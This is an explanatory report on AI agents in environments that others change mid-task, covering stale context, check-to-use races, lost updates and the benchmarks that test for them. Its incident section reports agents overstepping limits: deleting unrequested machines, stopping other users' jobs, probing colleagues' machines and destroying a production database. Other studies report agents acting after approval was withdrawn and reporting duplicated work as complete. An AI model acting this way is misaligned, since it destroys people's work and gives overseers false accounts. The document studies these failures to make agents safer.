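# AI agents in shared environments that other people and processes change while they work

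## What does it mean for an agent to share its environment?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run commands in a shell, click through a browser, or send requests to a mail server or a database. Companies now deploy agents on the systems their staff use every day, where colleagues edit the same files, automatic jobs delete old records, and other agents work on their own tasks. An environment is shared if people or processes other than the agent can change it during the agent's task, and static if it changes only when the agent acts. Most well-known tests of agents use static environments, but much of the work companies give agents takes place in shared ones.

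### Where an agent's information comes from

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the program around the model, sends the model a prompt with instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to print a file. The harness runs the call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds.

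Each round of a Codex conversation only adds text to the end of the prompt. OpenAI designed it this way so that its servers can reuse the computation from the previous round, which requires the old prompt to be an exact prefix of the new one. So when the working directory changes mid-conversation, Codex appends a new message and leaves the outdated one in place. Codex replaces the history only when the text grows past a set length, and it then condenses the conversation without reopening the files.

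If an agent read a file forty steps ago, its context (the text the model works from) therefore still contains the file as it was then. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, call tool results snapshots rather than live views, and give a small demonstration with an agent that maintained a shop's code. The agent read a settings file that set the free shipping threshold at 100. The threshold was then changed to 50 outside the agent's view. When asked whether an order of 60 would ship free, the agent answered no.

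Let *o* be what the agent got when it read a resource *R*. They call *o* stale at a later step *j* if it is still in the context and *o* ≠ read<sub>*j*</sub>(*R*), that is, if a fresh read would return something else. This definition includes many harmless cases, since a corrected typo in a comment makes *o* stale just as a new shipping threshold does.

An agent can reread the file at any time, but something has to prompt it to. According to *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns of a change only if the surrounding software triggers a new read or sends it a message about the change.

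### A private copy and a working system

The usual tests are unlikely to reveal this weakness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recommends starting each attempt in a separate, clean environment. The outcome is the state of that environment at the end. For an agent that books flights, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent's last message claims. Coding tests work the same way, according to *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026). The agent gets a task description and a codebase and works alone, and then the graders run tests on the resulting code. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues) describes the assumption behind such tests, that any change that matters comes from the agent itself.

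An invented example shows how a working system differs. Some paid orders in an online shop's order service have been stuck in the state "pending" since a faulty release five weeks ago. Late one evening, an engineer asks an agent to find and fix the bug in the repository and correct the stuck orders in the live database. Four kinds of outside actor can change the same repository and database while the agent works.

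- People. A teammate is tuning the same service and lowers the retry limit in its settings file from 5 to 2. Such edits are ordinary: Tan and colleagues found changes by the user in 59.0% of the real coding sessions they analysed.
- Scheduled jobs. At midnight a clean-up job deletes every order that has been pending for more than 30 days.
- Build and deployment pipelines. Whenever someone merges new code, a chain of automatic steps tests it and puts it live. Tonight's release also renames a column in the orders table.
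- Other agents. A second agent is upgrading the shop's payment library and edits dozens of files, the settings file among them. Lyu and colleagues list several products that already run agents side by side, including one, Kimi Agent Swarm, that coordinates up to a hundred on a single job.

The teammate can answer a question. The clean-up job cannot, and it has no way of knowing that somebody is halfway through a repair.

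### The vocabulary of outside changes

An outside change is any change to the environment that the agent did not make. If the agent reads the settings file at 11:20 and the teammate lowers the retry limit at 11:40, the agent then holds stale state, which is information it read earlier that no longer matches the environment. Any reasoning it does about retries is then based on the old limit.

At 11:50 p.m. the agent asks the database for all stuck orders and gets a list of 412. It spends fifteen minutes writing and testing a repair script, then runs it at 12:05 a.m. The time between reading a fact and acting on it is a check-to-use gap. Security researchers call the flaw this gap allows "time-of-check to time-of-use", or TOCTOU. In the textbook case, a program checks that a user may write to a file, an attacker swaps the file for a link to a different one, and the program then writes to the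 wrong file. The shop has no attacker, but the clean-up job ran at midnight, during the gap, so some of the 412 orders no longer exist.

If the script had run at 11:55, it would have marked those orders as paid, and the clean-up job would have skipped them. This is a race, a situation whose outcome depends on the order in which two actors' steps happen. A race can end badly even if neither the agent nor the job malfunctions.

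A lost update is a change that someone silently overwrites because they were working from an older version. Suppose two agents share a working folder and both open the settings file. One adds a line for the new payment library and saves. The other then corrects a timeout in its older copy and saves the whole file, which erases the new line. *S-Bus* (2026), a proposal for software that coordinates several agents, formally defines a lost update as two agents reading the same version of an item and both saving as though that version were still current, with no new read after the first save. Git, the version-control system most programmers use, catches many such collisions when it merges changes to the same lines, but a plain write to a file or a database field gives no warning.

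If the teammate messages the agent about the retry limit, the change is announced. The midnight deletion is a silent change because it leaves a line in a log that the agent has no particular reason to open, so the agent can find it only by looking again. *ClawMark* (2026), a test of office agents, calls these "loud events" and "silent mutations". Whether a change is announced or silent depends as much on how someone has set up the agent's notifications as on the change itself. In *ARE* (2025), a simulation platform from Meta, a test builder can choose to notify the agent only of messages from its user, of new mail, chats and calendar entries as well, or of everything. Under the narrowest setting, an incoming email is silent, though the agent can still find it by opening the inbox.

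Lyu and colleagues recorded a real race between two agents on a cluster run by Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. A bad release had left three services on a faulty version. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service, while agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of them, matching whatever version that service was running. A listed the affected services before the copy existed. At 4.5 seconds B read the faulty version, at 6.1 seconds it created the copy from it, and at 8.2 seconds A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the copy stayed on the faulty version, unnoticed because it was not yet serving customers. A saw the new copy in its closing check but judged it to be outside the incident, so a second check does not guarantee that an agent will catch such a problem. The two agents never wrote to the same object,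 so a rule against changing each other's files would not have helped.

If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have ended up on the good version. Database designers call a set of overlapping operations serializable if its result matches that of running them one at a time in some order, and the agents' operations were not serializable. Designers worked out how to enforce this property decades ago. One method locks a record so that others must wait. Another lets every transaction proceed, checks at the end whether anything it read has since changed, and restarts it if so. Operating systems have long offered file locks for similar reasons. These methods assume that operations are short and easy to repeat. That is true of a database transaction, which takes milliseconds, but an agent may think for minutes between reading and writing.

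### Why test builders hold the environment still

Test builders know that real systems move. They have mostly chosen static environments anyway, and their reasons are good ones.

A benchmark score is useful only if a second run gives roughly the same score. Some tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, used live websites that its builders did not control. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, 2025) reports that in the 15 months after the benchmark's release, sites changed their page structure, began to block automated visitors, or dropped features, such as a speedtest.net export function that one task relied on. These changes, along with vague instructions and faulty graders, led to more than 300 reported problems, which took a team of about ten people roughly two months to fix. One lesson XLANG Lab drew was to build more simulated environments. Even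 after these fixes, the research group Epoch AI found that about 10% of the tasks relied on live data from the internet, and called the benchmark unstable over time.

Test scores vary even when no outsider changes the environment. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the most and least generous allotments of machine resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The leading models on such tests are often only a few points apart. An unscripted colleague would presumably add more noise. Data left over from earlier runs can also distort results. Anthropic found that Claude gained an advantage on some internal tests by reading the Git history of previous attempts.

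Static environments are also much easier to grade. If only the agent can change the environment, then the agent caused every difference between the state before and the state after. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other office services. It saves a snapshot of each database before a task and compares it with the database afterwards, so no human or model has to judge the result. Restoring the snapshot also reverses any mistakes, whereas an agent that deletes mail from a live account may do permanent damage.

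*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a different project with a similar name, shows the extra work that giving this up requires. Its 153 tasks run on 144 live websites. To keep agents from placing real orders, the builders had to identify and block the final request in every task. To grade the runs, they recorded video, screenshots, network traffic, messages and browser actions, and had a second model judge the record. For the two models they checked, that judge agreed with human reviewers 85% and 93% of the time.

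Private copies also save time. XLANG Lab cut a full OSWorld run from over ten hours to minutes, mostly by running up to 50 copies at once.

The comparison table in *ClawMark* shows whether each benchmark's outside state changes between turns independently of the agent, which gives an idea of how common static environments are.

| Benchmark | Where the agent works | Tasks listed | Label in *ClawMark* |
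| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebArena | Self-hosted websites | 812 | Static |
| OSWorld | Desktop computer | 369 | Static |
| Terminal-Bench | Command line | 89 | Static |
| MCPMark | Services reached through a common tool protocol | 127 | Static |
| Claw-Eval | Simulated services | 300 | Static |
| ClawsBench | Imitation office services | 153 | Static |
| ClawMark | Office services over several working days | 100 | Dynamic |

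Two rows appear to contain errors. ClawsBench has 44 tasks, graded by comparing databases. The 153 tasks and the model judge in its row belong to ClawBench, the test on live websites, for which "static" would be a doubtful label. The table also lists a language model as the grader for Terminal-Bench, while Anthropic describes that benchmark's graders as deterministic. Neither error changes the label for the benchmark named in the row. OSWorld counts as "static" only if its live websites are ignored. The ClawMark team also chose the six benchmarks and had an interest in showing a gap that its own benchmark fills, so the six "static" labels are not a representative survey. But other groups describe the same practice. Tan and colleagues see it in most widely used coding tests, and *ARE* identifies SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real repositories, and τ-bench, where they serve customers,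 as tests that pause the environment while the agent works.

Some newer tests change the environment while the agent works, but in controlled ways. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) hosts its 31 websites itself, so outsiders can't redesign them, and injects emails and chat messages during tasks. Maldaner and colleagues run a scripted timeline of events on ten imitation web applications. Tests that need repeatable scores therefore have to exclude uncontrolled changes, but they can include scripted ones.

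Outside changes remain hard to time in tests. In *ARE*, the clock runs while the model generates its output, so a scheduled email arrives at an earlier step in a slow model's work than in a fast model's. *ClawMark* avoids this by changing the environment only between working days, but then no outside change can happen between a read and a write on the same day. Tan and colleagues trigger their edit when the agent reaches the relevant code, so the change comes in the middle of the work for every model. They also send a message with each edit, so their test gives little evidence of how agents handle changes they aren't told about.

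## How does someone else's change make an agent's action harmful?

An agent's action can become harmful when the agent reads some data and plans a change based on it, but another person or process alters the data before the agent writes. In the shop example, the midnight clean-up job deletes some of the 412 stuck orders after the agent lists them and before it runs its repair script.

The effect of the deletion depends on how the agent wrote the script. If the script updates each order by its number, the database finds no row for a deleted order and changes nothing. The agent may wrongly report 412 repairs, but it does no further damage, so the deletion is a harmless change, one that leaves the planned action safe. If the script saves each order whole and creates any that are missing, it brings deleted orders back as half-empty records, which the shop may then try to ship. In that case the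 deletion is an invalidating change, one that makes the planned action unsafe. Whether a change is harmless or invalidating therefore depends on the agent's plan, which the person or job making the change usually has no information about.

### Overwriting newer work

The agent's context still contains the settings file from before the teammate lowered the retry limit. At 12:10 the agent adds a timeout setting to this old copy and saves the whole file, which changes the limit from 2 back to 5. This is a lost update, and nobody gets an error message.

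Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested whether three command-line coding agents prevent overwriting someone else's concurrent edit. They first replaced the model with a script that issued fixed tool calls. Shell writes overwrote the concurrent edit in all three products, as did the built-in file tools of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, but Claude Code's file tool rejected a write based on an outdated read. When a real model, GPT-6.1 Sol, chose the steps instead, it kept the other edit in all 99 valid runs, either by rereading the file or by appending to it. The model's behavior prevented overwrites where the tools lacked a check, at least on these small tasks.

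Browser agents did worse. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to enter a value in a shared Google Sheets cell while others were editing, and all ten made entries that conflicted with someone else's update.

### Acting on a withdrawn approval

Suppose the finance team approves the live repair at 11:45, then withdraws its approval at 11:58 because it is about to close the month's accounts. The script and the database have not changed, so if the agent rereads the orders before running the script, it finds nothing wrong.

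Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, ran five models through 18 service tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agent either got no signal, got a factual notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change, out of 36 unless stated otherwise. Claude Fable 5 has smaller run totals because its provider's safety filter blocked some requests.

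| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The first column overstates how careless the models were, because in many of these runs no tool could have revealed the change. But an agent could have seen 14 of the changes by looking again, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of those cases and Gemma in 13. The status tool helped only GPT-5.6 Sol, which queried it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12. Notices worked much better, but they have to arrive before the agent sends the write. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures in the notice column, it sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could reach it.

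Ordinary scoring can miss this failure. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three τ-bench customer-service tasks and withdrew it just before the first write. Four of the five models made the forbidden change in every run. The official scorer gave them full credit because it compares only the database.

### Hitting a target that has moved

Suppose an agent has a repair script that sets the "status" column to "paid" for a list of orders, but before it runs, a release renames that column to "payment_status". With luck, the old name no longer exists and the script stops with an error. But if the release reuses "status" for delivery tracking, the script writes "paid" into the delivery record of every order on its list.

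Jiang and colleagues define this failure precisely. Let *s*<sub>c</sub> be the state when the agent checked, *s*<sub>u</sub> the state when its action takes effect, and Bind(*a*, *s*) the thing that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The action fails in this way when *s*<sub>c</sub> ≠ *s*<sub>u</sub> and Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>c</sub>) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>u</sub>). A browser agent that clicks a screen position is very vulnerable to this, because a pop-up or a late-loading advertisement can appear at that position before the click. Seven of their ten agents worked that way, and all seven failed every case in which the layout moved. The other three identified buttons and links through the page's code and passed those cases. If the intended button is gone, such an agent usually gets an error instead of clicking something else.

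Commercial products have had the same weakness. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about agents acting outside an approval, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In five of them, something changed after the approval. For example, someone rewrote an approved script, or a link to an approved folder no longer pointed there.

### Repeating an action that had already worked

After marking an order as paid, the agent asks the warehouse system to ship it, but the request times out. Either the request never arrived, or the warehouse booked the shipment and the reply was lost. If the agent sends the request again, the customer may get two parcels. In that case, the change the agent missed is the effect of its own first request. This can look just like a silent change by someone else, because it may happen after the agent has checked.

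*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 episodes on six simulated services. When the service had completed the action but its reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before retrying. When the request was delayed in transit and took effect 90 seconds after it was sent, they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. The experiment set that delay deliberately, so 56% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in real systems.

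Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve the second case. A request may be lost for good or only delayed, and until a delayed request arrives, every check returns the same result as if it had been lost. An agent that resends soon enough to finish the job when the request is lost will therefore also resend when it is delayed, and the original will then arrive and create a duplicate. If the agent knew the longest possible delay, it could wait that long before checking, but few services publish that limit.

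Being able to look up an action's result sometimes led to more duplicate actions. The strongest models duplicated 28% of actions on services with up-to-date records, but only 13% on services where they had no way to check, because there they mostly asked a human operator.

The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label attached to a request so that the service carries out any repeats only once. When Li let every service accept keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents still have to reuse the right key, and the way other keys are described can affect whether they do. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) offered GPT-5.6 Luna an extra key alongside the valid one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as a "Candidate recovery key".

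The agent is unlikely to tell the engineer about the second parcel. In 90% of Li's episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

### Undoing a change that was somebody else's

At 12:20 the agent finds that checkout tests which passed an hour ago now fail. The second agent has just upgraded the payment library in the same working folder. The first agent has been editing nearby code all evening, so it assumes it broke the tests. It restores the affected files from Git, which erases the upgrade.

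This mistake is easy to make because the agent's context records only its own edits. Developers have written rules against it. OpenAI's instructions for its coding model, in a copy posted as *gpt 5 codex prompt*, forbid reverting changes the model did not make unless the user asks. If unexpected changes appear during the work, the model must stop and ask. steipete (2025), in *Agent rules for git*, tells agents to ask before deleting a file to clear an error, since other agents are often editing adjacent files. These rules suggest that the problem occurs in practice, but they don't show how often.

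*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) measures a related problem, in which an agent trusts an old document over newer code. The document was AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, which no longer matched the project. Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Claude Code never rewrote code this way, and adding one sentence of instruction stopped Codex CLI from doing it.

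An agent's tools can also make working code look broken. Code-search services often keep the source text, the index of names and the map of which functions call which in separate stores. According to *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (2026), these stores don't all update at the same moment after an edit. An agent that receives a new function definition with an old list of the function's callers may "fix" a call that was already correct.

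Tan and colleagues found that agents also fail tasks by keeping a user's edit that conflicts with the goal, so leaving every outside change alone is not a solution.

### How likely is a change to fall in the gap?

Suppose changes to the things the agent has read arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per hour, and the agent acts *t* hours after reading. Divide that time into *n* short slices. Each slice contains a change with probability of about *rt*/*n*, so the chance that none does is (1 − *rt*/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches exp(−*rt*) as the slices get shorter. The chance of at least one change is therefore

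P = 1 − exp(−*rt*).

If one change in ten is invalidating, the same formula applies with *r*/10 in place of *r*. The table uses an illustrative rate of two changes an hour.

| Time between reading and acting | At least one change | At least one invalidating change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 5 minutes | 15% | 1.7% |
| 30 minutes | 63% | 10% |
| 2 hours | 98% | 33% |

Short gaps add up over a session. Twenty gaps of five minutes each leave the agent exposed for 100 minutes, with a 28% chance of at least one invalidating change.

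The formula assumes that changes arrive independently and at a constant rate. The clean-up job breaks both assumptions. It never runs between a read at 11:50 and a write at 11:55, but it always does if the write comes at 12:05 instead. People tend to make edits in bursts, which makes a change in a randomly chosen gap less likely for the same average rate. But an agent's gaps aren't randomly chosen, because engineers send agents to broken services, which their colleagues are busy changing too. The agent can also trigger an outside change itself, for instance by merging a fix that starts the deployment pipeline.

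The rate *r* also depends on how much the agent has read. Lyu and colleagues point out that agents search entire repositories and list everything in a cluster, and each extra item is one more thing that can change. Most of those changes won't affect the plan, so wide reading raises *r* but probably lowers the share of changes that invalidate it.

### Why language-model agents are exposed

Ordinary programs have check-to-use gaps too, but they are usually very short. If the environment changes twice an hour, a database transaction that takes ten milliseconds has about a 1 in 180,000 chance of overlapping with a change. Jiang and colleagues put a single reasoning step of a browser agent at 5 to 15 seconds, and Lyu and colleagues report that whole tasks can run for hours or days. People are slow too, but a person looking at the screen usually sees a pop-up appear, while most agents see nothing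 between observations.

An agent's context also keeps old readings beside new ones, so the model has to work out which is current. Liu and colleagues, whose free-shipping example appeared earlier, measured how often an outdated reading leads to wrong answers. They gave agents 40 questions that could be answered from a folder of documents. Before each run, they replaced at least one supporting sentence with a false one, then restored the original as soon as the agent had read the replacement. An agent that reopened the file would have found the right answer.

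Without help, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 of the 40 questions correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 24. All three scored 40 when nobody tampered with the files. A short alert that a file had changed raised the scores to 26, 23 and 31. Making the agent view the exact changes before answering raised them to 36, 31 and 38, but used many more tokens. The team's system, Concord, corrects the outdated passage in the agent's context, or removes it and makes the agent read the file again. With Concord, every model scored 40 and used fewer tokens than it did without help.

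Rereading mattered more than seeing the alert. In GLM 5.2's runs, agents that reread a file after seeing an alert were right in 17 of 18 cases, compared with 2 of 8 for agents that saw an alert but didn't reread.

These results seem to conflict with the 99 successes out of 99 in *Ring-0 by Default*, most likely because the tasks differ. Editing a file gives the agent a reason to open it again, while answering a question from something it has already read does not. Liu and colleagues also used only invalidating changes and made each one just after the read, so their figures are close to the worst case. The Concord prototype notices only edits made through one particular editing tool, so it would miss the teammate's edit if she used an ordinary text editor. It also doesn't correct summaries or plans that the agent has already drawn from the old text.

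### The gap in office and browser tests

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked at how many everyday tasks contain a check-to-use gap. Their TOCTOU-Bench starts from the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. They dropped the prompt-injection tasks and those needing only one tool call, which left 66. They reviewed the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand and found that in 56, an early call read something that a later call relied on still being true. Nothing changes during these tasks, so the 56 are opportunities for failure, and real failures could be far fewer.

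The study tested three countermeasures with GPT-4o as the agent. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor, which flagged risky pairs of tools from their descriptions, caught 14% of the vulnerable plans. Fusing two tools into one, so that the model does no reasoning between them, was much more effective at shortening the gap between the two steps. With all three countermeasures combined, the average gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

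The paper's main result is that the combination reduced vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, unless it counts only what the monitor flagged. The arithmetic fits that reading, since 14% of 55 is about 8 tasks, or 12% of 66. The drop to 8% would then be a difference of about three tasks. Fusing tools also removes the model's chance to think about what the check found, so it suits "find this file and share it" better than "read this message and decide".

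In Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, DynWeb, web pages actually change while the agent works. It has nine cases on purpose-built pages and five on real websites. In some the layout moves, and in others a value changes or a login code expires. In one case, the agent may buy a ticket only if it costs $600 or less, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is thinking. All ten agents still bought it. Seven of them failed all 14 cases. The other three handled the moving layouts but failed the remaining nine cases.

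Failure rates on the open web should be lower than these, because the builders timed the changes on their own pages to happen while the agents were thinking. In two of the real-site cases, an agent also fails if the share price or Bitcoin price has moved by the time the agent reports it, which a slow agent can hardly avoid.

The team tested two countermeasures on OpenAI's sample browser agent, running each case ten times and counting it as failed if any run went wrong. With a warning about page changes in the system prompt, the agent still failed every case. The second countermeasure was a simple commit guard, a check made as the action is about to take effect. It watched the page while the model was processing and cancelled the action if anything relevant had changed. The guard reduced failures to zero and added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

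A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the final check and the click. At two random changes an hour, the chance of one falling in that gap is roughly 1 in 14,000. But an attacker who controls a page can time a change on purpose. When the researchers tried this against the guarded agent, two or three attempts in every thousand succeeded.

The zero covers only wrong actions, though, not whether the agent finished its task. If the guard stops an agent from submitting an expired login code, the agent still isn't logged in. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that rotating advertisements and other harmless changes can also trigger the guard, but they don't report how often it stopped an agent unnecessarily.

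## Which real mishaps have come from outside changes?

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a 2026 case in which a user at the company authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, then its new flagship model, to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent didn't find them in the namespace it searched (a part of the system with its own list of names). Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, killed their active processes and force-removed worktrees. A worktree is a separate working copy of a Git repository, and removing one by force discards any changes not yet committed to the repository. The agent stopped after the user objected, and later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost.

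OpenAI doesn't explain why the names were missing. A colleague may have deleted or renamed the machines, which would be an outside change, or the agent may have looked in the wrong namespace. OpenAI also doesn't say who owned the killed processes.

One way to separate mishaps of shared environments from other agent errors is to ask whether the same action would have been harmless on a system that nobody else was using and whose records were all current. If so, an outside change, an outdated record or someone else's unrecognised work played a part. The virtual-machine case narrowly passes this test. Deleting three idle machines would have done little harm, and the possible loss came from work that the agent didn't know was there.

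### Stopping other people's jobs

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar substitution, adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user said "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on the computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic doesn't report a loss. It lists "honest mistakes" as a separate threat, in which an agent assumes that a shared resource is a test resource or that someone else's branch is its own.

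In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a more damaging case involving an early version of the model. A researcher asked it to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model took down all similar evaluations, including those of every other user. It had been specifically warned to be careful about this, so better information alone would probably not have prevented the damage.

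When a resource disappears, an agent may start searching other machines. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that noticed a resource was no longer there. It logged in to other running machines under its owner's name, then tried and failed to enter machines belonging to other employees. OpenAI saw this while replaying reconstructed sessions to test a new monitor, and judged it low in severity. It is evidence of a tendency rather than a real mishap, but the model's first steps match those in the virtual-machine case.

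### Working from an outdated record

Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure, keeps a state file listing everything it manages. If that file is missing or out of date, Terraform works from the wrong list. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the course provider DataTalks.Club, lost his production database this way in February 2026. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written as alexeyondata, he says he had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one.

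At about 10 p.m. Grigorev had Claude Code add a new website to the setup that already ran his course platform. Without the state file, Terraform began building everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. During this clean-up he gave the agent the Terraform folder from his old computer for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with the older one. It then ran `terraform destroy`, reasoning that this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates individually.

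The agent treated the state file as a list of duplicates, but it now listed the live course platform, which students were using for a current course. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of coursework, and all its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The faster support plan he bought that night added about 10% to his cloud bill.

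`terraform destroy` removes whatever the current state file lists, and that list changed between the decision to delete the duplicates and the command. This is the moving-target failure described earlier, except that the agent made the change itself, using an old state file its user had just supplied. The old file still described the production system well enough for the command to destroy it, so its age alone doesn't explain the failure. Grigorev blames himself, because Claude had advised him to keep the two projects apart and he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, adds that the agent was running in a mode that skips requests for permission.

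An outdated record can also cause harm when a person acts on information drawn from it. Amazon said that one of several outages on its shopping site in early 2026 involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The role of AI in these outages is disputed. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document about the outages, written for a meeting, originally mentioned AI-assisted changes, and that someone deleted the mention before the meeting. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved code written by AI.

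### Several agents in one folder

Many first-hand accounts come from programmers who run several agents in the same copy of a repository. A programmer who writes the blog spikelab had ten Claude Code sessions open on one repository when Git listed every file in it as untracked. A commit from 3:33 that morning had deleted 876 files from the repository but left them on disk. The session that made the commit had been working on an audio transcription tool, and nobody had asked it to delete anything.

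All ten sessions shared Git's index, a single file that records what the next commit will contain. At some point the index disappeared, and a script that automatically staged each edited file created a new index containing only the file just edited. A second script then committed the result. Git treats any file missing from the index as deleted, so the commit removed almost every file. A language model wrote the commit message, "chore: remove archived logs and obsolete project files", which made the accident look like routine tidying. The owner restored all the files from the previous commit.

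Claude worked out this cause by reading its own session transcripts, and one step is doubtful. According to the account, the index vanished for a moment while another session replaced it. But the account also describes Git replacing the index by an atomic rename, which should never leave the index missing. The sessions ran in a container that shared the folder with the host computer, which might have weakened that guarantee. The author doesn't report trying to reproduce the failure.

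Mikhalev (2026), in *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents*, tested what happens when two writers share an index. With a pause of 200 milliseconds, all 333 commits contained the other writer's file, and 4 files were lost in 2,000 tries. Neither problem occurred when each writer had its own worktree. The test confirms that a shared index mixes up writers' work, but a file in the wrong commit is a much smaller failure than the loss of 876 files.

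*A Claude Code subagent wrote 25 posts into our working tree* (rulestack, 2026) describes a better-established case from 15 September 2026. A Claude Code session had started a subagent, a helper agent with its own task, in the same folder. The subagent added 25 draft posts to a file while the parent session was resolving a conflict between two versions of the repository. The parent finished by running `git rebase --skip`, which Git suggests at that point, and this erased all 25 drafts. Git couldn't restore them because nobody had committed or staged them. They survived only because the subagent had left a copy outside the repository. rulestack also published a short script that reproduces the loss with three ordinary shell commands in place of the subagent, so readers can check the cause without an AI model.

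Users of the code editor Cursor have reported similar losses. In *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, a user describes subagents that overwrote one another's edits. Attempts to recover with Git's reset commands then reportedly wiped older uncommitted work, including the project's rules for AI tools. Another thread, *Sessions silently switch git branch when another session opens a different branch*, describes how one session changing branch leaves every session in that folder working on different files. A reply explains that this is normal when sessions share a single working directory.

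Agents can overwrite each other's work even when each has its own copy of the files. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler together, each in its own copy of the repository. The agents claimed tasks by creating lock files and merged one another's work before submitting their own. This went well while there were many independent bugs to fix. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. They lost time rather than data, since 16 agents made no more progress than one. Carlini solved the problem by having an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files, so that each agent had different files to debug.

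In *They share a disk*, PHP Boy Scout (2026) describes checking for collisions on an ordinary machine while running about a dozen agent sessions at once, each on a different project. A monitor gave a single alert when a previously unchanged repository gained changes. In about a week it gave five alerts, all caused by sessions doing their assigned work in the right place. The developer had also caused some initially unexplained deletions and renames by tidying folders by hand without telling any of the agents.

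This quiet week is only weak evidence that collisions are rare. The monitor reported each repository only once, so it would have missed a second session writing to one that had already changed. A single week is also too short to rule out anything but fairly high rates. By the earlier formula for random changes, if collisions averaged three a week, there would still be a 5% chance of a week with none.

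### The same race without a language model

In October 2025, a race between two copies of an ordinary automated program caused a major outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, according to the company's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Other computers find it through DNS, which translates names into network addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly writes new plans for these DNS records, and three independent copies of another, the Enactor, apply them.

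1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of the newest.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. The first Enactor, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan for DynamoDB's regional address with its old one.
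5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and so removed every network address for DynamoDB in that region.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to step in. They restored the DNS records after just over two and a half hours, but failures in services that relied on DynamoDB continued until the following afternoon, more than 14 hours after the start.

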